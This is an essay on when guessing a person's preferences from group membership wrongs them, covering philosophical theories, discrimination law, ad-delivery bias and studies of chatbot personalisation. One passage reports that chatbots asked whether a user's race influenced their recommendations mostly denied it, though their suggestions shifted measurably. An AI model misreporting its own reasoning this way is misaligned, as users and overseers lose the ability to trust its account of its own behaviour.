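In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is the right foundation. They describe a job applicant whose opioid addiction has taken away his capacity for autonomous choice. If a manager rejects him because of a racial generalisation, he can still complain that she didn't treat him as an individual, even though he has no autonomy for her to disregard.

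They propose that we should respond to people's agency, which is the broader capacity to act on beliefs, desires and intentions. On this account, group evidence is acceptable if it is plausibly connected to whatever leads the person to act. The parent who takes someone in a white coat for a doctor relies on such a connection, because being a doctor leads people both to wear the coat and to help sick children. An admissions officer who rejects an applicant because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate has no such connection. Belonging to that group doesn't by itself explain what the applicant will do.

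People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore what others do together. Munch and Knudsen imagine two students who apply jointly to a college that teaches in teams. The admissions officer averages their separate scores and doesn't consider their joint letters or how they would work together. An assistant would make a similar mistake if four friends agreed to have a vegetarian dinner and it booked a steakhouse because each of them likes steak.

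Munch and Knudsen think the basic fault here is a mistake about evidence, which often leads to a moral wrong but doesn't have to. A Black man who predicts from crime statistics alone that he will commit a crime reasons as badly about himself as the admissions officer does about the applicant, but it is unclear whether he wrongs anybody. So even if the assistant's guess about the stranger fails this test, we need a further argument to show that it wrongs her. One such argument is that it is unfair to blame or punish people for things that don't reflect their agency, but a dinner suggestion neither blames nor punishes her.

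Liu and Liang (2021), in *What it means to respect individuality*, also try to separate individualised evidence from mere statistics. They say race could be individualised evidence of a person's income if we could reasonably believe that some mechanism made everyone's income depend on race, but that in reality we can't reasonably believe this. By the same test, the stranger's age isn't individualised evidence of her taste in films, because nothing about turning 68 makes everyone like historical dramas.

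Liu and Liang want people to give priority to individualised evidence when it is accurate, and to rely more on the base rate when that evidence is unreliable. The weighting formula does the same, so an assistant that follows it can respect the stranger's individuality in Liu and Liang's sense.

Sarah Moss makes a more modest demand, the rule of consideration. When forming beliefs about a person, we should often keep in mind that she might be an exception to the statistics. An assistant that gives the stranger a 60 per cent chance of preferring a drama has left room for this possibility, but if it then shows her only dramas, it acts as if the chance were 100 per cent. In cases like this one, the assistant can easily follow Moss's rule by including a few other films.

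### Can a belief wrong someone?

The man on the bus only formed a belief, whereas Dewey's turned customers away and the woman at the Cosmos Club gave Franklin an order. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. Beeghly defends the related view that stereotyping can be a form of wrongful discrimination even in thought. Her examples of silent stereotyping include an employer who interviews a young woman, expects her to have a baby within ten years, says nothing and hires her.

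It is hard to say what the new employee has lost, since she has the job and will never know about the thought. But people do care what others silently think of them, and many would be hurt to learn that a friend had long thought they were a thief. Bolinger thinks beliefs can probably wrong people, but builds a theory that doesn't depend on it.

If beliefs can wrong people, their content must matter a good deal. A waiter who silently assumes that the stranger likes pierogi has hardly wronged her. She has more reason to complain if he assumes that she votes as her priest tells her to, because that implies she doesn't think for herself. The assumption about her vote would also violate Eidelson's condition about choices. Yet both assumptions are guesses about her preferences from the same demographic facts, and the guess about her vote could even have better statistics behind it.

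This view is also difficult to apply to software because it assumes that someone holds a belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Theories about how an assistant treats people don't depend on the answer.

### Moral encroachment

Moral encroachment is the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it. *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?* (Marley, 2023) compares it to pragmatic encroachment, the older idea that practical stakes raise the standard of evidence. A guess good enough for choosing a film might therefore not be good enough for accusing someone of theft.

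Bolinger develops a theory of this kind about accepting a claim, which means taking it for granted. Someone who accepts that Franklin is an attendant treats the question as settled and plans accordingly, while someone who only thinks it 95 per cent likely still allows for the chance that he isn't. In Bolinger's theory, statistics can justify accepting a claim only if becoming certain of it would not change what one should do.

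Bolinger gives no formula, but with two options the comparison is simple. Let q be the probability that Franklin is an attendant, b the benefit to the woman of getting her coat a little sooner, and c the harm of giving a guest such an order. Handing him the ticket is better than waiting for someone in uniform only if

q × b > (1 − q) × c, which is the same as c/b < q/(1 − q)

If q is 95 per cent, the limit on the right is 19. If the insult is more than 19 times as bad as the wait, the woman should wait, although she should hand over the ticket if she were certain that Franklin is an attendant. Since certainty would change what she should do, she isn't entitled to take that for granted.

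Bolinger argues that one mistaken order, though it may not seem that harmful, forms part of a pattern, because people often take Black professionals for staff, including professors for custodians. Repeated often enough, such mistakes deprive Black people of chances to show authority and limit their opportunities. Bolinger compares this to Derek Parfit's example of a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that makes no perceptible difference to any victim's pain. Together they cause severe pain, and each has a strong reason not to take part.

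People may also accept a claim if their evidence is strong in a way that probability doesn't capture. Suppose a company owns 90 per cent of a town's buses, only its buses are blue, and an unidentified bus injures someone. It seems wrong to hold the company liable on that figure alone. If the company owned only half the buses, but a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time said the bus was blue, holding it liable would seem permissible, even though 80 per cent is less than 90.

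One explanation is that the company's share of the buses is the same whichever bus caused the injury, while the witness would probably have said something else if the bus had been green. Individuating information often has the same advantage over a demographic prior, though the weighting formula doesn't account for it. The proportion of older women who like dramas would be the same even if the stranger hated dramas, but her own rating of a drama would probably be lower.

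The theory also permits many guesses. In one variant, a visitor to the club wants a drink and walks towards Franklin, thinking he looks like an attendant. All attendants wear nameplates, so the visitor will discover the mistake before speaking to him. The visitor may take the guess for granted, because the only harm is a pointless walk. In another variant, Franklin comes to a costume party dressed as an attendant and a woman hands him her ticket. He has less reason to complain, because he chose clothes that would make people think he works there.

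Someone who wears a band's T-shirt to a record shop invites the assistant to talk about that band. A woman of 68 who looks her age hasn't invited the assistant to guess her musical preferences from it, and she can't easily hide her age.

### Can morality change what the evidence supports?

Critics of moral encroachment object that ethics has no bearing on what is likely to be true. If 95 of every 100 Black men in a club are staff, the chance that a particular one is staff doesn't fall just because a mistake would hurt him. Someone who adjusts her beliefs to avoid insulting people engages in wishful thinking, even if she means well.

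Bolinger's version survives this objection because it doesn't change the 95 per cent estimate. The moral stakes affect only whether 95 per cent is enough for the woman to stop considering the alternative, and they matter because she will probably rely on what she takes for granted. A bribe for believing that Franklin is an attendant would not be a reason to accept that claim. But this reply makes the view less radical than it first sounds. A critic could agree that treating a likely claim as certain is reckless, and call this a rule about conduct. Bolinger disagrees, since taking something for granted is a state of mind that responds to evidence and can exist before a person acts.

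Bolinger reports that Moss and Basu are more sceptical about using demographic statistics even to estimate how probable something is for a particular person. One difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups, which can give different odds. Franklin was a Black man at the club, but he was also wearing a suit, and the club's attendants wore uniforms. If the woman had judged by his suit, she might have found it very unlikely that he worked there. The odds seemed to favour her guess because she chose one of his groups over another.

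For the stranger, the assistant can likewise use figures for 68-year-old women in Poland or, if it knows her former job, for retired translators of Chinese. It can combine the two sets of figures using partial pooling.

### Accurate figures in the wrong conditions

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, looks for a fault in the statistical belief itself that doesn't depend on moral stakes. People who know an accurate statistic also have some idea, usually unstated, of the conditions under which it holds. If that idea is wrong, they apply the statistic to cases it doesn't fit.

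Suppose a survey correctly finds that older women in Poland watch more historical dramas than younger women do. The reason might be that a public channel broadcasts them on weekday afternoons, when most younger women are at work. The finding would then be weak evidence of what either group would choose on a streaming service, where people can watch at any time, and an assistant that relied on it there would make bad predictions.

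Munton argues that this fault can occur in beliefs about anything, but that it also explains why people worry about demographic generalisations in particular. Someone who thinks the survey shows what older women are like, rather than what was on television when they were at home, will expect the difference to appear everywhere. This account avoids the objection to moral encroachment because it identifies an ordinary error in the reasoning. But it explains less when a true generalisation is used under the conditions that produced it, as with the Cosmos Club figures, which came from the building where the woman used them.

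Katherine Puddifoot also denies that an accurate stereotype always improves judgements. According to *Introduction to the book symposium* (Trakas, 2025), she thinks that whether applying a stereotype helps depends on several factors, not just its accuracy and whether the evidence about the person is ambiguous. The experiment with the construction worker and the housewife suggests another, since participants' stereotypes affected how they interpreted the same ambiguous act. If an accurate belief about a group distorts what people notice about its members, their judgements may be worse than if they had never held it.

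### Harm and demeaning meanings

Blum thinks discrimination is wrong because of what it does to people, not because it ignores their individuality. He imagines an employer called Yvonne who hires only people with a particular golden skin tone, which some members of every race have. She is unfair to the applicants she rejects, because skin tone is irrelevant to the job. Another employer, Amy, rejects a qualified Black man out of prejudice against Black people. Blum thinks Amy's act is worse because it also expresses a widespread judgement that Black people are worth less than others.

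Blum calls such widespread judgements stigma. He distinguishes stigma from subordination, which means keeping a group in a worse economic, political or social position. An employer's prejudice against people from Kansas might be as strong as a prejudice against Latinos, but it does less harm because it adds to no stigma. A person can also add to stigma or subordination without being prejudiced. Blum's example is cab drivers who pass by Black customers because they fear robbery. He thinks this is morally problematic even if the drivers feel no hostility and rely on sound statistics.

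The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that whether discrimination is wrong depends on what the act means. She defines discrimination neutrally, as drawing a distinction between people on the basis of a trait, and argues that it is wrong when it demeans some of them by treating them as less than equal. Whether an act is demeaning depends on the group's history and social position, and not simply on what the person intended, so the same remark can demean one group and be harmless to another.

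This applies to tastes as well as jobs. A correct guess about what someone likes can be insulting because of the role that goes with it. Beeghly mentions a scene in Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man* in which a white partygoer demands that a Black stranger sing a spiritual. The stranger might well know and love spirituals, and the partygoer expects to enjoy his singing. The demand is still demeaning because it casts him as an entertainer for white guests.

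Suggesting pierogi to a woman in Poland normally implies nothing of this kind, but it might in a country where people look down on Polish immigrants and joke about their food. An assistant that recommends a film to the stranger because it is easy to follow also implies that women of her age can't follow difficult ones, even if she would have picked the film herself.

### The law

American courts have rejected some uses of accurate generalisations about groups. *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups* (Shin, 2016) discusses *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The employer required women to pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average and would draw more from it. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, the federal law against discrimination in employment. "Even a true generalization about the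 class", the Court said, was not enough to disqualify an individual whom it didn't fit.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result for insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). It struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different premiums based on actuarial data.

The philosophical accounts of individuality don't fully explain *Manhart*. People mostly don't choose how long they live, so charging women more for their longevity doesn't obviously disregard how any of them has shaped her life. The employer also couldn't have known when a particular woman would die. It could have considered her health or whether she smoked, but her sex would still have improved the estimate.

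Shin starts from the fact that American law protects only certain groups. An employer who refuses to hire people from St Louis out of irrational dislike probably breaks no discrimination law. Shin argues that the law singles out classifications such as race and sex because of the lasting and unjust inequalities connected with them. So the right to be treated as an individual is in practice a right not to be treated according to one of the listed classifications. Shin connects the ban on inferences from these groups with respect for autonomy, but concern about inequality between groups explains why the law lists them.

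Some of the cases Shin cites do concern preferences. In *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), a case about electoral district boundaries, the Supreme Court objected to equating a person's race with particular political views. The government was drawing districts for everyone, and a voter couldn't opt out of the assumption by saying what she thought, as an assistant's customer usually can.

### The stranger's dinner

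The woman at the Cosmos Club guessed for her own convenience, and Franklin was the one who suffered when she was wrong. The pension fund used its generalisation to charge women more. An assistant that suggests a restaurant, by contrast, is trying to please the person it is guessing about. That person knows better than anyone what she wants to eat, and the assistant can ask her in one sentence.

The table applies each account to the simplest case. The assistant has only the stranger's age, sex and country, and it suggests a place that serves pierogi. She is free to turn the suggestion down. The philosophers don't discuss this case, so the verdicts are inferences from their theories.

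| Account | Verdict on the suggestion | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schauer: all judgements generalise | Permits it | The figures are wrong |
| Lippert-Rasmussen: use all available information | Faults it if the assistant could easily have asked | Questions would be a nuisance, or the suggestion serves as a question |
| Eidelson: respect autonomy | Permits it | The assistant ignores choices she has told it about, or assumes she couldn't want anything else |
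| Munch and Knudsen: respond to agency | Depends on whether her group helps explain what she orders | Better evidence of what leads her to choose a dish |
| Moss: remember exceptions | Permits it | The assistant treats the guess as certain |
| Basu: beliefs can wrong | Probably permits it | The guess is insulting in itself |
| Bolinger: match evidence to stakes | Permits it | The assistant books the table without asking |
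| Munton: check the conditions | Depends on where the figures come from | They come from conditions unlike hers |
| Blum and Hellman: avoid stigma and demeaning acts | Permits it | The guess adds to a low opinion of her group |

Lippert-Rasmussen's account is the strictest here because it depends on what information the assistant could have had, which makes it demanding when asking is easy. The stranger could immediately tell the assistant what she wants for dinner, and that information is highly relevant. But an assistant that asked ten questions before naming a restaurant would waste her time, and she might not know what she wants until she sees some options. The assistant can also get the missing information from her answer to a suggestion, such as "There's a good Polish place nearby, or would you like something else?"

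The agency account distinguishes between the assistant's guesses. Living in Poland has a plausible connection with her choice of pierogi, since someone who grew up eating them may order them for that reason, though the assistant knows only where she lives now. It is harder to say how being 68 would lead someone to choose a historical drama. The account doesn't specify how detailed the connection has to be, and an imaginative person could invent one for almost any statistic. The account would be more useful if it included a test for telling real causes from plausible stories.

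In Bolinger's theory, it matters that asking is easy, even when nothing serious is at stake. Suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure that the stranger would like the Polish restaurant. Booking a table without asking saves her a question if the assistant is right and spoils her evening if it is wrong. Booking is acceptable only if a spoiled evening is less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as answering a question. It is surely worse than that, so the assistant should ask first. If the assistant only suggests the restaurant, a wrong guess bothers her about as much as a question would, so the suggestion is acceptable. She is also likely to correct a wrong guess before it does any harm, just as reading the nameplates corrects the bored visitor's.

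Quietly leaving Sichuan restaurants off the list is harder to defend on these accounts. The averages are the same, but the stranger may never notice that anything is missing, in which case she can't correct the guess. The assistant has treated a probability as a certainty, which breaks Moss's rule. It has also settled the question when it could easily have asked, which fails the tests of Bolinger and Lippert-Rasmussen. Eidelson could add that the assistant has made a choice that was the stranger's to make. Blum and Hellman would have less to object to, unless leaving out the restaurants implied that a woman like her couldn't appreciate them.

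Whether a guess wrongs someone also depends on what the guess is about. Catholics in a country may tend to hold a certain view on divorce, and an assistant could assume the stranger shares it and select her news accordingly. She has more reason to mind this than a plate of pierogi, because many people believe they have worked out their moral opinions for themselves. Asking her about divorce would also be intrusive when she only wanted the news. The assistant could instead ask which newspapers or topics she would like to see, without needing to know her religion or her views on marriage.

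## What happens when group-based predictions are acted on?

If an assistant leaves Sichuan restaurants off the stranger's list, she will probably never use it to order from one. The assistant's records will then seem to support the guess that she prefers pierogi, whether or not she does. Economists have studied a stronger version of this problem in hiring, where acting on a belief about a group can make the belief true.

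### Self-fulfilling beliefs

Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *The Theory of Discrimination*, pointed out that a worker's skill depends partly on investments that employers can't see, and that workers have less reason to make them if employers won't reward them. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed this idea into a model with two groups that are identical at the start. In both groups, some people can train for a skilled job easily and others only with great difficulty. Employers can't see who has trained, only each applicant's group and a noisy signal of training, such as a test result.

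Training is worth it for a worker if

cost of training < value of the job × (chance of getting it if trained − chance if untrained)

In an invented example, the skilled job is worth an extra $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training varies evenly across workers from nothing to $10,000. Of the people who train, 40 per cent clearly pass the test and 60 per cent get an unclear result. Of those who don't train, 20 per cent get an unclear result and 80 per cent clearly fail. Employers lose three times as much from an untrained worker as they gain from a trained one, so they hire only applicants who are at least 75 per cent likely to have trained. They therefore hire everyone who clearly passes and no one who clearly fails. Whether they hire someone with an unclear result depends on what they believe about the applicant's group.

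| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe has trained | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result has trained | 92% | 67% |
| Do employers hire people with unclear results? | Yes | No |
| Chance of the job, if trained | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job, if untrained | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share that trains | 80% | 40% |

The last row matches the first, so the employers turn out to be right about both groups. They would also have been right if they had believed that 80 per cent of group B trained. Their belief about group B doesn't have to be accurate at first, because whenever they think that fewer than half of its members have trained, they reject unclear results, and 40 per cent then train. A single employer can't change this by being more generous, because workers decide whether to train based on the whole job market.

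Coate and Loury asked whether affirmative action would get rid of such beliefs, and found that it might or might not. In the example, employers hire 84 per cent of group A. If a law made them hire 84 per cent of group B as well, 80 per cent of group B might start to train. But in another stable outcome, only 20 per cent train, and employers have to hire three-quarters of the people in group B who clearly failed. Training then hardly improves anyone's chances of being hired.

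### From skills to preferences

An assistant that acts on a false belief about a group's preferences can also produce data that seem to support the belief. Suppose there are 100 older and 100 younger viewers, and in each group half like only historical dramas and half like only horror films. The assistant wrongly believes that older viewers prefer dramas, so it offers a drama to 80 of them and a horror film to 20, and does the reverse for younger viewers. People watch the film only if it is the kind they like. Older viewers then watch 40 dramas and 10 horror films, while younger viewers watch 10 dramas and 40 horror films. A developer who trains the next version on these records will find a large difference in taste between the groups, although there is none.

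The assistant's belief is still false, unlike the employers' belief. The records would show this if they included what the assistant had offered, because both groups accepted half of the dramas and half of the horror films they were offered. But if the assistant had never offered older viewers a horror film, there would be no acceptance rate for their group to compare with the other's.

The belief would become true only if people's tastes changed. The stranger might grow fond of historical dramas because they always come first on her list, while someone who would have loved horror films never sees one. This is a plausible conjecture, but Coate and Loury's model doesn't support it. Workers in the model respond to a financial incentive, whereas people don't learn to like horror films in order to be offered them. For the same reason, the model's bad outcome under affirmative action has no obvious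 counterpart here. Offering older viewers more horror films doesn't weaken their reasons for finding out whether they like them.

### Job and housing advertisements

Researchers have measured one part of this process, unequal exposure, in advertising. On Facebook, an advertiser writes an ad and chooses an audience. Each time someone in that audience opens a page with room for an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction that takes into account advertisers' bids and each ad's likely relevance to that person. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads to test whether the auction affects who sees them.

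In one study, job advertisements aimed at identical audiences reached very different people. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber industry jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75 per cent Black for jobs at taxi companies. The audience for the same advertisement also changed with its budget, from over 55 per cent male on a very low budget to under 45 per cent male on a high one, presumably because other advertisers bid more to reach women.

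Users' reactions might have caused some of these differences, for instance if men clicked on the lumber jobs more often and the platform adjusted. To test this, Ali and colleagues ran advertisements with stereotypically male or female pictures that were over 98 per cent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the picture. The platform still delivered the two kinds of advertisement to different audiences, so it was probably using the picture to predict who would be interested.

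An advertising auction can turn a small difference in predicted interest into a large difference in exposure, even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose the platform expects 1.2 per cent of men and 1.0 per cent of women to click on an advertisement for a lumber job, while a rival advertisement with the same bid has an expected rate of 1.1 per cent for both groups. If these are the only two advertisements, every man sees the lumber job and no woman does, although women are almost as interested.

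Ali and colleagues didn't test how accurate Facebook's predictions were, or whether women who saw fewer advertisements for lumber jobs became less interested in those jobs. They also caution that they can't say how job and housing advertisements are delivered in general, because they measured only their own.

In June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against discrimination in housing. The complaint alleged that Meta used information related to users' race and sex to predict which advertisements would interest them, so the people who saw a housing advertisement differed in race and sex from the audience the advertiser had chosen. Meta settled immediately. It denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, Reuters reported in *Meta Settles Lawsuit over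 Discrimination in Housing Advertising Tool* (2022).

Meta also had to build a system to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, a January 2023 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, gives the targets for the end of that year. For the vast majority of housing advertisements, the two audiences had to differ by no more than 10 per cent in 91.7 per cent of cases for sex and 81.0 per cent for estimated race. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

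*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the new system with real advertisements and found that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The evaluation also criticises the settlement for counting how often an advertisement appears instead of how many people see it, and for letting Meta reduce a difference by showing the advertisement to fewer people. If an advertisement reaches 900 men and 600 women from an evenly divided audience, cutting the men to 600 meets the target without reaching any more women. An alternative method in the evaluation reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so Meta could have reduced the differences without this loss.

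### Can people lose by disclosing their group?

Facebook's users didn't choose to have the platform predict their interests from their race or sex. In other cases, people fill in a form with their age or sex because they expect a better result. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, tested this expectation on medical predictions. They propose a requirement called fair use, which has two conditions. No group should get less accurate predictions by disclosing its attributes than it would get from a model trained without them:

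error of group g with its attributes ≤ error of group g without them

Nor should any group be able to get more accurate predictions by claiming to be another group:

error of group g with its own attributes ≤ error of group g with another group's attributes

A developer can check the first condition by training one additional model without the attributes. Suriyakumar and colleagues did this for a model that screens for sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep.

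| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Using people's age and sex reduced the overall error by one percentage point, but it made the predictions worse for men under 30 and for women over 60, the stranger's group. These numbers come from the data used to train the model, and some groups are small. The increase in errors among men under 30 amounts to only one or two people. There is stronger evidence from tests on new patients in six clinical datasets, where the same type of model significantly violated fair use for at least one group in four of the datasets.

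More information can make predictions worse for some people because a simple model may be unable to use an attribute for one group and ignore it for another. Suppose 25 young men and 25 older women like a film, while 24 young women and 27 older men don't. A model that ignores age and sex predicts that nobody will like it and makes 50 mistakes. A second model adds points for age to points for sex and predicts that people above a cut-off will like the film. It makes at least 24 mistakes, and when it makes only 24, it is wrong about all the young women, whom the first model got right.

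No choice of points can predict all four groups correctly. The scores of a young man and an older woman add up to the same total as those of a young woman and an older man, because each pair contains one person from each age group and one of each sex. If both people in the first pair are above the cut-off, at least one person in the other pair must be too. A separate adjustment for each combination of age and sex, as in the multilevel model described earlier, would solve this but requires enough data about each combination.

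Suriyakumar and colleagues found that no single training method worked for every dataset. Some methods helped one group and harmed another. A simpler remedy is to use the model without group attributes for any group they harm.

They also tested a model that predicts deaths among patients with acute kidney injury. When it used race, its predictions became significantly less accurate for Black men and for men whose race was recorded as "other". Reporting any other race would have lowered the error rate for men in the "other" category by 5.6 percentage points, which violates the second condition.

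A developer could apply the same test to films by comparing how well users like their recommendations with and without demographic information. But fair use only protects groups on average, so unusual members such as the retired translator could still get worse recommendations by stating their age.

### Adapting without being asked

People can also reveal their group to a chatbot unintentionally. In the experiment by Kantharuban and colleagues, some of the invented users hinted at their race by mentioning something associated with it, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. These hints shifted the chatbots' suggestions towards places with more people of that race, though less than when users stated their race. Writing in a dialect associated with a racial group had little effect on which places they suggested.

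The researchers then asked the chatbots, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had only hinted at their race, the chatbots said yes at most 7.7 per cent of the time. These answers were unreliable, so a user can't find out whether a chatbot has used her group just by asking it. When Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't acknowledge any influence, the neighbourhoods it had suggested to Black users were on average 17.8 per cent Black, compared with 11.3 per cent when users gave no clue about their race.

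In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether three small open models inferred a user's group from stereotypical cues. They wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model associated with the user. After six rounds of requests about things stereotypically linked to Asian people, such as miso soup, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral requests. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 24.6 per cent and zero.

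The models rarely mentioned these groups when the user asked directly, for example "What is my race?" But when one such user asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender, the probe still found the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations with Llama.

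Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct this by adjusting a model's internal activity towards the user's stated identity. When users had stated no identity, the researchers tried adjusting the activity towards "no information", but the models' answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Six stereotyped requests in a row are unusual, so the effects might be weaker in real conversations.

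If a user likes miso soup, an assistant can suggest other Japanese dishes without guessing her race. An assistant that instead infers her group from her tastes, and then predicts her other tastes from that group, replaces good evidence about her with poor evidence and may insult her.

Voice assistants can also guess a user's age and gender from their voice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models on two kinds of task. In the first, the model chose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation without being asked to consider who was speaking. In the second, it was told to adapt to the speaker, for example by recommending a men's or a women's razor. Models that adapted better to gender in the second kind of task also tended to give more stereotyped answers in the first. The pattern was weaker for age.

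Stating the speaker's age or gender in the prompt improved the requested adaptation but also increased stereotyping. Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotyped continuation for elderly speakers 53 per cent of the time when it had only their voices, and 85 per cent when the prompt also stated their age. It could recognise 88 per cent of elderly speakers as elderly by voice, so its balanced voice-only answers didn't come from failing to recognise their age.

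These results don't prove that better personalisation must increase stereotyping. The study tested only eight models, using synthetic voices and quite narrow tasks. Users also asked for adaptation in only one of the two kinds of task, so a model could in principle learn to adapt only when asked.

### Does it matter how the user reveals her group?

Most of these experiments signal a user's group in only one or two ways and treat the result as the model's response to the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of cue: first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". It covers 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice sent to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The right answers didn't depend on the user's race or gender.

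The models' answers depended more on the kind of cue than on the group it signalled. When two different cues signalled the same race, the resulting changes in the answers correlated at about 0.66, compared with about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled two different races.

The choice of cue could even reverse which group appeared to get more favourable answers. This happened for race in eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, and for gender also in eight. Using only one cue would have given the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure inconsistency between cues more than error.

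Cues carry other information besides group membership. African American Vernacular English changed OLMo's answers more than it changed the other models', but when the researchers asked OLMo to guess the user's race, it never inferred from the dialect that the user was Black. It seems to have responded to the wording itself. An assistant might therefore treat groups differently without classifying anyone, so preventing it from guessing users' race would not solve the problem alone.

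Tonneau and colleagues studied advice where group membership should make no difference, not recommendations about tastes. But their results are a reason to be careful with the other experiments too. A model that stereotypes a user who states her age may treat her differently if she only mentions her grandchildren.

### When ignoring the group serves people worse

Removing group information can also do harm. In the sleep apnoea example, leaving out everyone's age and sex would raise the error for women under 30 from 26.8 to 38.1 per cent.

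On health questions whose answers depend on biological sex, the speech models had the opposite problem to stereotyping. Even when told to adapt to the speaker's voice, they chose the men's answer for only 32 per cent of male speakers, but the women's answer for 83 per cent of female speakers. Most of the models could recognise male voices, but they favoured the women's answers regardless of who was speaking. They adapted much more accurately when the prompt stated the speaker's gender. An assistant that ignores the speaker's sex on such questions can give bad medical advice.

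It is harder to say when group membership is relevant to preferences. When users gave no clue about their race, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 405B suggested were on average about 51 per cent White and 9 per cent Black. A Black user who wanted to live among other Black people would have had to say more about herself to get useful suggestions than a White user who wanted mostly White neighbours. But assuming that every Black user wants this would steer people towards segregated areas, and Kantharuban and colleagues warn that such assumptions are especially dangerous given the history of housing discrimination in American cities. A user could instead say that she wants a large Black community nearby, or a short commute, and the assistant could act on that without guessing her preferences from her race.

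## How can a system learn what an individual wants?

An assistant doesn't have to guess when a user says what she wants. Many users say little, so the assistant must decide whether to ask them or rely on the information it already has.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose that 70 per cent of the stranger's group prefer Polish food and 30 per cent prefer Sichuan food. Let the wrong restaurant count as 1 unit of inconvenience, so that a question that counts as 0.1 is a tenth as bad. If the assistant guesses Polish, it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the expected inconvenience is 0.30. If her answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask whenever the question's inconvenience is less than 0.30. Without information about her group, the assistant would be wrong half the time, and the threshold would be 0.50.

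Knowing the group helps only when asking a question is fairly burdensome. If the burden is 0.10 of a bad dinner, the assistant should ask whether or not it knows the group. If the burden is 0.40, knowing the group lets the assistant guess instead, with an expected loss of 0.30. The saving is never more than 0.20. Asking is also more worthwhile when the answer can be reused. If it will guide ten dinners, and the assistant would otherwise repeat the same guess each time, the question is worth asking even if it is as burdensome as two bad dinners.

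A wrong guess may also insult the stranger by implying that a woman like her must want pierogi. If p is the share of the group that prefers Polish food and s is the extra cost of the insult, asking pays when

cost of the question < (1 − p) × (1 + s)

If the insult is as bad as the wrong restaurant, s is 1 and the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.60. The threshold can't rise above 0.70, because beyond that the assistant would do better to guess Sichuan, which is wrong more often but doesn't insult her. Some guesses are insulting even when correct, like the partygoer's demand for a spiritual in Ellison's novel. Since such a guess insults the person whether it is right or wrong, an insult of 0.20 would raise the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50.

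Answers can also be wrong, because people misread questions, change their minds and misjudge what they will enjoy. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, participants repeated only about 80 per cent of their survey answers two weeks later. If a is the chance that the answer is right, asking is worthwhile when the burden of the question is less than a − p.

| Chance that the answer is right | Threshold with the group | Threshold without the group |
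|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.20 |

In the last row, an answer of "Sichuan" that is 70 per cent reliable exactly cancels the 70 per cent prior in favour of Polish food. This leaves the assistant with even odds, so the answer can't improve its guess. The same answer still helps an assistant that doesn't know her group.

### Letting a model write the questions

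This rule covers one question with two possible answers, but an assistant has to choose from endless possible questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model should choose them. They describe the goal as minimising a weighted sum of the effort of answering and the difference between the model's later choices and the person's own. The ask-or-guess rule is the simplest version of this. Their system instructs GPT-4 to read the conversation so far and write another question that is informative and easy to answer, but it doesn't calculate the sum.

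Follow-up questions are useful because people often describe their preferences ambiguously. Someone who says she enjoys articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit, or she may want to improve her serve.

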